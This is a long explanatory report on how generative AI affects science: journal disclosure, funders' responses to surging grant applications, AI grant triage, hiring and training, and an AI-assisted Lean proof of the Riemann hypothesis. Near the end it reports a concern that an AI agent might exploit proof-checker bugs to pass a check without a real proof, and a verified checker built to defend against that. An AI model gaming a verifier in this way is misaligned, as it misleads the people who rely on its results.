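*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* offers a better approach to those cases by matching disclosure to risk. It defines risk as the chance that an AI error goes unnoticed multiplied by the harm the error would do in later research. Language editing is low on both. Statistical analysis and code are high on both, because readers can't see the errors without repeating the work, and later studies may build on them. Literature review falls in between, since a false reference is easy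 to detect but an idea credited to the wrong person is not.

The same paper compares disclosure to registering clinical trials before they start, which researchers at first resented as a sign of distrust. Over about a decade, registration became a mark of quality, largely because leading journals required and displayed it. Disclosure of AI use could also become a mark of quality if journals asked for detail where hidden errors are dangerous and did not ask about trivial uses. Springer Nature has instead begun asking authors to declare AI copy-editing, which exposes them to readers' distrust for a use that does little harm.

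## What have research funders done?

Unlike journals, which judge finished work, research funders rely mainly on written proposals, and AI has made these much easier to write. Some funders were receiving more applications than they could properly review, so funders had begun to change how they award grants before Nature's editors reportedly asked them to.

### Why cheap proposals strain grant review

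The European Research Council (ERC) is the European Union's funder for research that scientists propose themselves. Its president describes how it chooses projects in an open letter, *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (Leptin, 2026). Each of the ERC's 91 expert panels meets twice in Brussels to judge a round of proposals, first to draw up a shortlist and then to interview applicants and rank them. This worked well when a panel had between 50 and 150 proposals, but some now have more than 250. The ERC has added panel members, but a very large group can't discuss proposals properly, and there is only time to discuss a limited number in a one-week meeting.

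Suppose a funder can afford 100 grants and experts spend 12 hours on each application.

| | 1,000 applications | 2,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate | 10% | 5% |
| Total reviewing time | 12,000 hours | 24,000 hours |
| Reviewing time per grant | 120 hours | 240 hours |

The extra 12,000 hours are worthwhile only if the larger pool contains better projects. It might, since AI helps people who have good ideas but write English badly. But a researcher with average chances needs ten applications to win one grant at the old success rate and 20 at the new one, so the increase in applications gives everyone a reason to apply even more often.

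A well-written proposal also used to be some evidence of an applicant's ability, because writing one took weeks of skilled work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* argues that AI weakens this evidence, so funders must either find new ways to evaluate applicants or accept more mistakes about whom to fund.

### How fast are applications growing?

The ERC publishes figures soon after each deadline. The figures below come from the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025), its announcements on Consolidator Grants (ERC, 2026) and Advanced Grants (ERC, 2026), and The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Starting Grants are for early-career researchers, Consolidator Grants for mid-career researchers, and Advanced Grants for established researchers.

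| Scheme | Deadline | Applications | Change from previous call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | October 2025 | 4,807 | +22.4% |
| Consolidator | January 2026 | 3,060 | −2% |
| Advanced | August 2026 | 3,458 | +3.9% |
| Starting | October 2026 | 7,710 | +60.4% |

The success rate for Starting Grants fell from 12.2% to 8.8% in the call that closed in October 2025, according to EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), a summary of a Nature news report, projects a success rate of 4.8% for the latest call, with at most 373 grants available. The budget also fell, from €705 million to €594 million. If applications had stayed at 4,807, 373 grants would have meant a success rate of 7.8%, so the smaller number of grants accounts for about one point of the projected four-point drop.

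AI is unlikely to explain most of the 60% jump. The ERC used to accept applicants two to seven years after their PhD, but for the latest call it accepted them from zero to ten years after. This doubled the window, so applications could have risen by 60% even if eligible researchers were no more likely to apply than before. Established researchers had the same AI tools in August, and their applications barely grew. However, applications to both the Advanced and Consolidator schemes had grown by about a third the year before, and the ERC bars many unsuccessful applicants from the next call, which holds numbers down after a surge.

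Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That period began before ChatGPT existed. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes the competition for grants partly to AI and partly to tighter finances, which leave researchers with fewer opportunities and more pressure to win them.

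The most direct evidence about AI comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It reported that AI tools had enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. These were extreme cases, and only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. AI has probably increased the number of applications, but none of these figures measures the increase.

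### What the rules say

NIH (2025) issued the strictest rule for applicants on 30 July 2025, and it has applied since the 25 September deadline. NIH won't consider a proposal if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it, on the grounds that the ideas are not the applicant's own. It accepts AI for "limited aspects" of preparing a proposal but doesn't define "substantially". If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case to misconduct investigators and suspend or end the grant.

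The same notice limits each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, including renewals and resubmissions but not most training or conference grants. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that an application counts towards the year in which NIH's advisory council is due to consider it. In June 2026, UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* still told researchers to track their totals. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) also reminds reviewers that they may not use AI for their critiques.

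UKRI launched its policy on 23 September 2024, according to WiredGov's *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment* (2024), which lists lower language barriers among the benefits of AI. In June 2026 UKRI and six other British organisations revised the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* (2023). They added examples of what applicants may and may not do and a passage on how funders use AI, and repeated that reviewers "must not input our confidential funding applications into generative AI tools".

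The ERC is more relaxed about applicants' use of AI. In its position on AI (2023, last updated 25 March 2026), it accepts that researchers use AI or other people's help to brainstorm, search the literature and revise text, but applicants still bear "full and sole authorship responsibilities". The ERC announced detailed guidelines for reviewers on 24 March 2026 (ERC), the day before Nature's editorial.

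The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to delegate the evaluation to AI or disclose the proposal. The ban on delegation applies even when the proposal stays confidential, so a reviewer may not ask for a summary from a model running on their own computer, or ask any model whether a review has missed something important. Reviewers may use AI to look up a topic or polish their language, as long as they don't disclose anything confidential.

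The European Commission, which runs the wider EU research programme, published guidelines on 20 March 2024. They recommend that researchers avoid generative AI in peer review and evaluation, and that funders help applicants use it transparently, according to EUbusiness. In Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024), Leptin called a ban on using AI to write proposals "unpoliceable". NIH introduced something close to such a ban in 2025, which it says it enforces with detection technology.

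All these rules deal with writing and judging proposals. They don't determine how much of the funded research an AI agent may do.

### Who bears the cost of each remedy?

A cap like NIH's doesn't affect most applicants, but it also does little to reduce reviewing. Even if every applicant over the limit in 2024 had submitted ten proposals, a cap of six would have removed less than 5% of the total. It is more useful as protection in case many people start submitting 40 each. It would do almost nothing for the ERC, whose problem is the number of people applying. The ERC's 2027 programme normally allows only one proposal per applicant, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*.

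The ERC therefore tried to make unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying. On 16 April 2026 Leptin announced that each existing ban would last an extra year. Her letter explaining the decision did not mention AI. Researchers protested in an open letter, and critics feared that the plan would "discourage bold ideas", according to Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry* (2026). This fear is reasonable, because applicants whose risky proposals failed would have to wait longer to try again. On 29 April the ERC (2026) dropped the change for four schemes and kept wider restrictions only for Synergy Grants, which go to small teams.

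UKRI announced a broader package of eight measures, which it is introducing from October 2026. It wants to halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031. One measure is "demand management", which means working with universities and other research organisations to limit applications where UKRI expects too many. Universities then have to do some of the selecting, and researchers whose own university turns down their application never get an outside opinion. UKRI will also test having its staff reject weak applications before review. That saves experts' time, but the staff may know less about the subject.

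Requiring disclosure takes little effort but doesn't reduce the number of proposals. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare substantive use of AI, and the charity promises not to use the answers in its assessment, so honest applicants don't face the loss of trust that discourages authors from disclosing. NIH's rule gives applicants a stronger reason to hide their use of AI, and applicants wrongly flagged by a detector may lose a chance of funding.

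Interviews test whether applicants understand what they have proposed. UKRI will use them for higher-risk awards, and Google DeepMind notes that Britain's Medical Research Council, which is part of UKRI, recently brought them back for shortlisted applicants. They take up applicants' and panels' time, and because they come after shortlisting, they don't reduce the work of reviewers who read the initial applications. Funders could instead rely more on applicants' track records, but this favours people who already have funding. Frontier Threads' *AI Research, Research Tools, and Biomedicine* (2026), a newsletter that commented on a later Nature editorial about the surge in grant applications, warns that relying on track records would entrench large institutions.

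UKRI also plans more distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals. This is the only one of these remedies that adds reviewers as applications increase. In the example above, each applicant would spend 12 hours reviewing whether the call attracted 1,000 people or 2,000. But applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and those who used AI to save time on their proposals may be tempted to use it for the reviews too.

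AI-assisted screening can harm applicants by wrongly rejecting their proposals. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a network that UKRI supports, had let AI reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person read them. After a backlash, CRANE agreed to review all the rejected proposals again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

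A test published that month suggests why rejecting half is risky. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) used six freely downloadable models to score 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The best model's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the model's bottom half would remove about 31% of the proposals that reviewers place in their top tenth, compared with 50% if half were rejected at random. Rejecting only the model's bottom tenth would remove 3% or 4% of those top proposals but would save reviewers only a tenth of their work.

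These were fairly small models, and the strongest current ones may do better. UKRI is being more careful than CRANE by first comparing AI's assessments of old applications with the decisions people made. Even if the two match well, AI could have learned the faults of past decisions. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, point out that panels reasonably prefer projects that already have data, measures and partners. A language with few speakers may then stay poorly studied because no earlier research has provided these.

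AI-written proposals may also make funded research more conventional. Коваленко (2026), in *ШІ допомагає готувати грантові заявки, але звужує розмаїття наукових ідей* ("AI helps to prepare grant applications but narrows the diversity of scientific ideas"), summarises a study of about 6,000 US proposals and 131,000 awards. Proposals with more AI-generated text were closer in meaning to projects that had already won funding. A funder that used AI trained on past winners to choose among such proposals could end up funding a very conventional set of projects.

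People don't agree much either. In Yusuf's data, individual reviewers' scores had an average correlation of only 0.24 with one another, and panel members' scores 0.38. This is the best argument for a lottery, in which experts remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. If luck already decides many close cases, a draw would be quicker and more transparent. But the strongest applicants would lose whatever advantage a final ranking gives them. A lottery also favours anyone who enters more often, so with AI-written proposals it would need a strict limit on entries. UKRI's eight measures do not include one.

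### Paying for checks, data and access

Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay, *Conjecture machines*, calls on funders to give scientists access to the best AI agents, prepare public data for agents to use, pay for more experimental testing, and let peer reviewers use agents. It argues that agents have made hypotheses easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive.

The company develops such agents, including Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses, so it stands to gain if public money pays for access. It suggests letting researchers pick tools "without excessive approvals or complex procurement", which would help companies sell agents as well as save scientists time. Its better argument for access is that scientists need to use agents to evaluate them independently.

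The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories, which are too expensive for most universities. Google DeepMind wants public investment in such laboratories, and suggests that public laboratories rent out bench space and equipment time to people with computational predictions to test. The case for testing doesn't depend on the company's interest, since a laboratory can check a hypothesis from any source. Google DeepMind pays some independent scientists to run experiments that check agents' hypotheses, but it also supplies them with Co-Scientist, so a public funder would be more neutral.

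Data also needs steady funding, because someone has to document it, check its quality and maintain the software that agents use to retrieve it. Google DeepMind cites OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse health data securely, as a model for controlling what agents can see in sensitive records.

UKRI's funding call *Enabling AI adoption across science and engineering* already supports exploratory projects that bring together AI specialists and experts in other fields. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* recommends that funders spend more on studying how science works and on testing how well AI does research tasks. It cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% felt they had enough training.

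If funders have to choose, public money is better spent on testing and data than on agents. Companies have strong reasons to get their agents into laboratories, sometimes at a discount, but few profit from checking whether an agent's idea was wrong. More agents without more testing would also leave more ideas unchecked.

Paying for any of this without a larger budget would mean fewer grants. If the ERC moved a tenth of its latest Starting Grant budget into laboratories and data, the projected success rate would fall from 4.8% to about 4.4%. Larger budgets are far from certain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* warns that governments may cut research spending if they believe AI can do much of the work, even though checking its output creates new work for people.

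## What must universities change in hiring, promotion and training?

Researchers write so many papers and proposals largely because universities hire and promote people who have published a lot and won grants. Hiring committees now have to judge publication lists that may include papers an AI research agent mostly wrote. Turner (2026), writing in *What Counts as Impact?* as a member of a promotion committee, thinks most people on such committees have long known that the number of papers is a poor measure but still use it.

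### Why counting papers used to work

The biologist Ran Blekhman explains the habit in *What is biology research for?* (Blekhman, 2026). Blekhman lists five goals of biology: to explain how living systems work, improve health, build shared resources such as datasets, train new scientists, and keep the trust of the public that pays for it. Papers are not on the list, but for most of the 20th century it was hard to write one without advancing at least one of the goals. A paper about a biological mechanism, for example, usually left behind a dataset and a student who had learned the methods. A committee that didn't understand the science could therefore count papers as rough evidence that someone had done some work.

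An LLM can now produce a plausible paper in a day without anyone collecting data or learning anything. Fake and careless papers existed before, but Blekhman argues that even a marginal paper took some labour and resources. Most of biology still has some protection because experiments are slow, but computational biology has much less because an AI can fabricate a whole study on a computer.

Good writing has also become a worse guide to quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of LLM use in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints. After researchers first used an LLM, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who had not, depending on the preprint server. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without LLMs, but less likely if they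 were written with them.

The increase in output may not all be due to LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues date a researcher's first use of an LLM to the first paper in which they detect it, and someone who is publishing more at the time has more papers in which it could be detected. But the result on writing should worry any committee that skims papers, because polished prose can now hide weak research.

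Blekhman expects that committees without a better measure will fall back on the prestige of the journal. Kusumegi and colleagues also fear that reviewers will rely on an author's reputation and university. Either would hurt the researchers LLMs seem to help most. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers after they started using LLMs, compared with 24% to 46% more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

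### Do AI users really publish three times as much?

The best-known evidence that AI helps careers comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that Nature published in 2026. The study analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics to focus on scientists who use AI rather than those who develop it.

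They trained a small language model, BERT, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Its first examples came from eight AI journals and conferences, and a second round used a wider set of publications that mostly carry AI papers. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers, and the model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875, where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

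Most of these papers use older kinds of machine learning, such as networks that recognise images. LLMs appear only in papers from the last few years, and a chemist who asked ChatGPT to tidy up a paragraph would usually not count as an AI user. The study therefore provides little evidence about machine-written papers.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI was the cause. A laboratory with plenty of money, data and programmers is more likely to use machine learning and would probably publish more even without it.

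In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues classed anyone who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user. People who write more papers are also more likely to have used AI in one of them, so AI users can look more productive even if AI didn't help them. For example, suppose half of all scientists write one paper each, the other half write nine each, and a random 0.75% of papers use AI. The AI users will have written about 1.7 times as many papers as everyone else, on average.

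Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers were similar and still found an advantage for AI users, so AI probably helps, though how much of the threefold difference it explains is unclear. But a committee that counts papers will favour AI users whatever the cause, and this gives young scientists a reason to choose topics that suit AI.

### Is science becoming a monoculture?

If many scientists make that choice, other topics may suffer. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, compare the danger to growing a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole field vulnerable to one disease. They think scientists may come to prefer questions and methods that AI handles well. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers used more questionnaires, which are easy to put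 online, and fewer measures of people's actual behavior.

They call this a monoculture of knowing. They also warn of a monoculture of knowers, in which AI replaces people of varied backgrounds and training. The AI would seem neutral but would reflect the outlook of its developers and its training data. Scientists might not notice the loss, because they could mistake the hypotheses they can test with AI for all possible hypotheses.

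Hao and colleagues' results partly support the worry about questions and methods. They used a model to map papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together. In each field they repeatedly sampled 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, and measured how far the most distant paper in each group lay from the group's centre. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, which were concentrated in areas with a lot of data. A topic's popularity and its priority for funders made almost no difference.

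The study found that AI papers cover a range of topics nearly 5% narrower than other papers do. This figure doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed since AI arrived, though many readers have taken it that way. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026), for instance, says that the range of topics under investigation shrinks by nearly 5%, and the study's own summary says much the same. The other 99% of papers can still cover as much ground as ever. Science would narrow only if AI projects replaced work on subjects with little data.

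That could well happen, given how universities judge people. Requarth points out that scientists facing a tenure review can't risk spending years on an uncertain idea, so they choose projects that will reliably yield papers. In a 2015 Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 69% thought the focus on quick results had too much influence on research.

The other well-known figure, a 22% fall in engagement between researchers, measures citations. Hao and colleagues checked how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. Papers citing an AI study did so 22% less often than papers citing other studies. Hao and colleagues call these groups of papers "lonely crowds" and think they lead to more duplicated work. Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, because the papers citing an AI study also cover slightly more ground,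 and authors have less reason to cite work on a different subject.

A more direct way to look for a monoculture is to check whether papers have grown more alike since ChatGPT appeared. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) did this by comparing the terms used in random pairs of papers from each year, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Mathematics and physics papers stayed as varied as before. Computer science papers became more alike, but they had been doing so for years as the field converged on deep learning. Biomedical papers seemed to converge quickly after 2022, but most of the change disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases from items such as licences and lists of contributors.

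This is good evidence against a sudden, general narrowing, but weaker evidence against the loss of small specialities, because two random papers share so few terms that researchers could abandon several minor topics without changing the average much.

LLMs may broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted LLMs cited more books and slightly newer papers, and did not favour famous work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports broader citation across 69,209 health informatics papers, and authors from a wider spread of countries. That spread should bring more points of view, unless the authors all rely on the same few models.

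So far, machine learning as a research method seems to draw scientists towards data, while LLMs used for searching and writing have not visibly narrowed science. AI research agents, which can also choose the topic, are too new to have had much effect on these figures.

### What could committees judge instead?

Turner suggests asking, for each item on a candidate's CV, which of Blekhman's goals it advanced and what the evidence is. Turner's school at the University of Virginia already recognises software and programming libraries in its promotion policy. One of the letters in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery* proposes giving special weight to reuse. By that standard, a dataset that hundreds of studies rely on could count for more than a long list of unchecked papers.

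Reuse of a researcher's software or data is harder to fake than a publication list, but it takes years to build up, so it helps little in hiring for a first job. Committees would also have to look at how the software or data helped other people, because if they only counted datasets, researchers would soon use AI agents to produce them.

Schaffner and Torgler want universities to assess judgement itself. Like Trattner, they want researchers to record their choices as they work, including which alternatives they rejected, when they overruled the AI, and how they decided a result was valid. Papers rarely include these details, and Schaffner and Torgler cite the physicist Richard Feynman's complaint, in his Nobel lecture, that polished papers hide the blind alleys. A candidate who found duplicates in a test set and dropped an exciting result because of them has shown good judgement, but may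 have no publication to prove it.

Schaffner and Torgler recognise the main difficulty, which is that AI can write rationales too. An agent could keep a well-reasoned diary of decisions for a project that no person had thought about, and the date on each entry would show only when it was saved. Answers to any standard test of judgement may also be imitated, so they also want to question researchers about changed assumptions and failed replications.

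Such questions work best in person, where a candidate can't consult a model, and this is more practical for universities than for journals or funders. If four professors each spent three hours questioning each of five finalists, the total would be 60 hours, which is little for an appointment that may last 30 years. Interviews favour confident speakers of the local language, so committees should give more weight to what candidates understand than to how smoothly they explain it.

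Choosing the five finalists from perhaps 200 applicants is harder, and committees are most tempted to count papers at this stage. A committee could instead ask each applicant for two or three pieces of work with a short record of the decisions behind them, and ignore the rest of the publication list. Applicants would then gain nothing by listing 40 papers instead of three, though they could still use AI to help fake the record of decisions.

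### What happens to people who learn by doing the work?

Researchers develop judgement partly by doing routine work, such as reading papers, cleaning data and fixing code. If AI does that work, laboratories may need fewer beginners. Hao and colleagues compared teams that used AI with teams that did not. They counted anyone who had not yet led a project as "junior".

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
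| Junior scientists per team | 2.89 | 1.99 |
| Established scientists per team | 4.01 | 3.58 |
| Average years before a junior scientist leads a project | 8.70 | 7.33 |

Juniors who used AI led projects 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't, but teams that used AI had 31% fewer juniors. Analysing existing data may need fewer people than running experiments, with or without AI, so the smaller number of juniors doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone. Hao and colleagues also report that juniors who used AI were more likely to ever become leaders, but the statistical support for this is weak.

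Current AI could replace far more junior work than the older methods in that study. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman writes that if he had to choose between today's AI systems and 20 staff with PhDs or on their way to one for the White House Council of Economic Advisers, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". The head of a laboratory with a tight budget might reasonably decide the same. But if every laboratory did, there would soon be too few experienced people to check what the AI produced. Universities exist partly to train people, so they have a reason to pay for junior posts that a single laboratory would cut.

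Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports a survey by MIT doctoral students in which 70% of early-career mathematicians were reconsidering an academic career and 76.3% expected more difficulty finding a post. The survey measures expectations, not lost jobs, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it.

For those who do get a place, the effect of AI on learning seems to depend on how they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments that randomly assigned access to AI. In one, software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those without it. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's work at first but left them worse at working alone, especially if they had asked for solutions instead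 of hints.

By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test, gaining about a quarter more from the session than students without it. Part of that advantage remained a week later.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to start with.

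These are short experiments on narrow tasks, and none of them shows whether a doctoral student who uses AI for five years learns to recognise a bad research question. The longest study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming practice website from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among those connected with two elite competitions. That is probably because people have to qualify for these competitions without AI, which selects for those who use it to practise better rather than to avoid practising.

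Universities could apply the same idea to doctoral training. Students could use AI for most of their work, but at fixed points they would have to analyse data or defend a method without it. Supervisors would then see who was falling behind while there was still time to help. *Beyond replacement anxiety* goes further and proposes that students still do some reading, drafting and coding themselves as part of their training, even where AI could do it faster. It also recommends that institutions credit researchers for checking and supervising AI's work, which a publication list doesn't show.

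### What have universities done so far?

Many doctoral students already use AI for some of their writing. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all US dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics since 2019 for *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* They found AI writing in none of the dissertations filed before 2023 and in 29% of those filed in 2026. It was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries and in lower-ranked programmes.

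Graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research, and more likely to go into industry, than others from the same programme and year. This may be because they learned less, or because students who have already decided on industry have less reason to work hard on a thesis. The pattern was strongest among students from the United States, who are less likely to need help with English.

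Gross and colleagues found few university policies on AI that explicitly cover dissertation research. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Even if all those disclosures came from the 29% with AI writing, at most about one in six of that group disclosed it. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that most academic staff now use AI in some way, but universities have not agreed on what separates acceptable help from dishonesty, and many staff also keep quiet about their use.

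Existing university rules mostly repeat those of publishers. AACOM's *Policy on Faculty and Preceptor Use of Generative AI in Research*, a template from an association of American osteopathic medical colleges, contains the usual rules on authorship, accountability and disclosure. Published rules on how hiring or promotion committees should treat papers made largely by AI are hard to find, though some universities may have unpublished ones.

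The faults in the system are older than AI. *GenAI is not breaking academia. It highlights what was already broken* (2026), a post on the blog governance across borders, argues that AI mainly removes the friction that had made bad arrangements bearable. Writing a paper used to take months, which limited how far anyone could exploit a committee that counted papers. Agarwal and Konana say in *Publish and Perish* (2026) that the measures universities built to evaluate their staff now speed up the decline of scientific integrity.

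A university that stops counting papers for promotion while others continue takes a risk, because its young researchers may later apply for jobs at those universities. But it could gain an advantage in hiring by picking good researchers whom others have overlooked because of their short publication lists.

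## Do the same rules work when the AI's results are correct and important?

Most of the measures so far protect scientists from large numbers of weak papers. They suit The AI Scientist, whose best-known paper reported a method that didn't work and tested it partly on the data used to train it. By the autumn of 2026, though, AI systems were also solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Submission limits and text detectors don't help decide whether such a result is right or who deserves credit for it.

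### How computers checked a proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from a family of simple exceptions. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

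Alpöge released his result as 17 million lines of code in a language called Lean, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). There is also a version in words, more than 250,000 pages long, which Alpöge held back because it was so hard to read, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). A referee who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to read it all.

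In Lean, an author writes the statement of a theorem and its proof as separate pieces of code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls a proof formal if it has passed an exhaustive check of this kind, down to the foundations of mathematics.

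But the kernel will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for "natural numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. That version couldn't be proved, but a subtler mistake might produce a provable statement that isn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

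There was little risk of this with the Riemann hypothesis because its statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean code that experts check. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers, accepted the whole argument. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker finished in less than half an hour. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking a major proof normally takes months.

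Programmers found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, because AI models had become good at looking for them. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof, though Breitner had never seen one try without being asked to. Breitner's response was con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The official Lean kernel and the outside checkers gave the same answer as con-leche, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them. This agreement matters because Huxiu reports that Claude wrote con-leche's kernel, which makes con-leche's own check look circular.

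### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean code is weaker evidence when nobody has run these tests. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, nearly half of them with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining tests, which nobody had run yet, would fail.

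Even a complete formal proof may rest on definitions that nobody has read. Buzzard's example is a proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which needs about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library just to state the theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) fear in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalizing everything as fast as possible would do lasting damage, and this example is a good reason to take them seriously. If later work builds on a faulty definition, Lean will still accept proofs about the wrong objects.

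A formal proof also doesn't have to explain why a theorem is true. After the Riemann proof passed its checks, Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what people did about this in the following ten days. A group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI models in writing a 265-page explanation. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

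The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, thinks the profession should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", such as explaining a result, refereeing it, and finding its best proof. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT compare proofs to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, and gold stops working as money because anyone can make it. (Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic but says he held his views before taking that job.) Universities that still reward the first proof would be rewarding the part of the work that AI now does best.

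Someone who knows the field also has to judge which results are significant and deserve attention, because a proof-checking kernel accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is deep or trivial. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October papers included apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI models had drawn up that ranking. *No. 027* (Torres, 2026) reports that mathematics submissions to arXiv rose by about 79% in the year to August, while the number of expert referees did not increase.

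Some older rules fit this situation badly. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis but requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and international acceptance, as Huxiu explains. The wait is meant to give experts time to find mistakes. In this case computers checked the proof for mistakes in a day, but mathematicians may still need about two years to understand it and agree on who contributed what.

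Formalization can catch human errors as well. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a rival 940-page manuscript on the same problem by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, who said himself that it was far from ready. A journal would have struggled to find two referees for it, but about 90 volunteers and their coding agents put it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

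### Who got there first?

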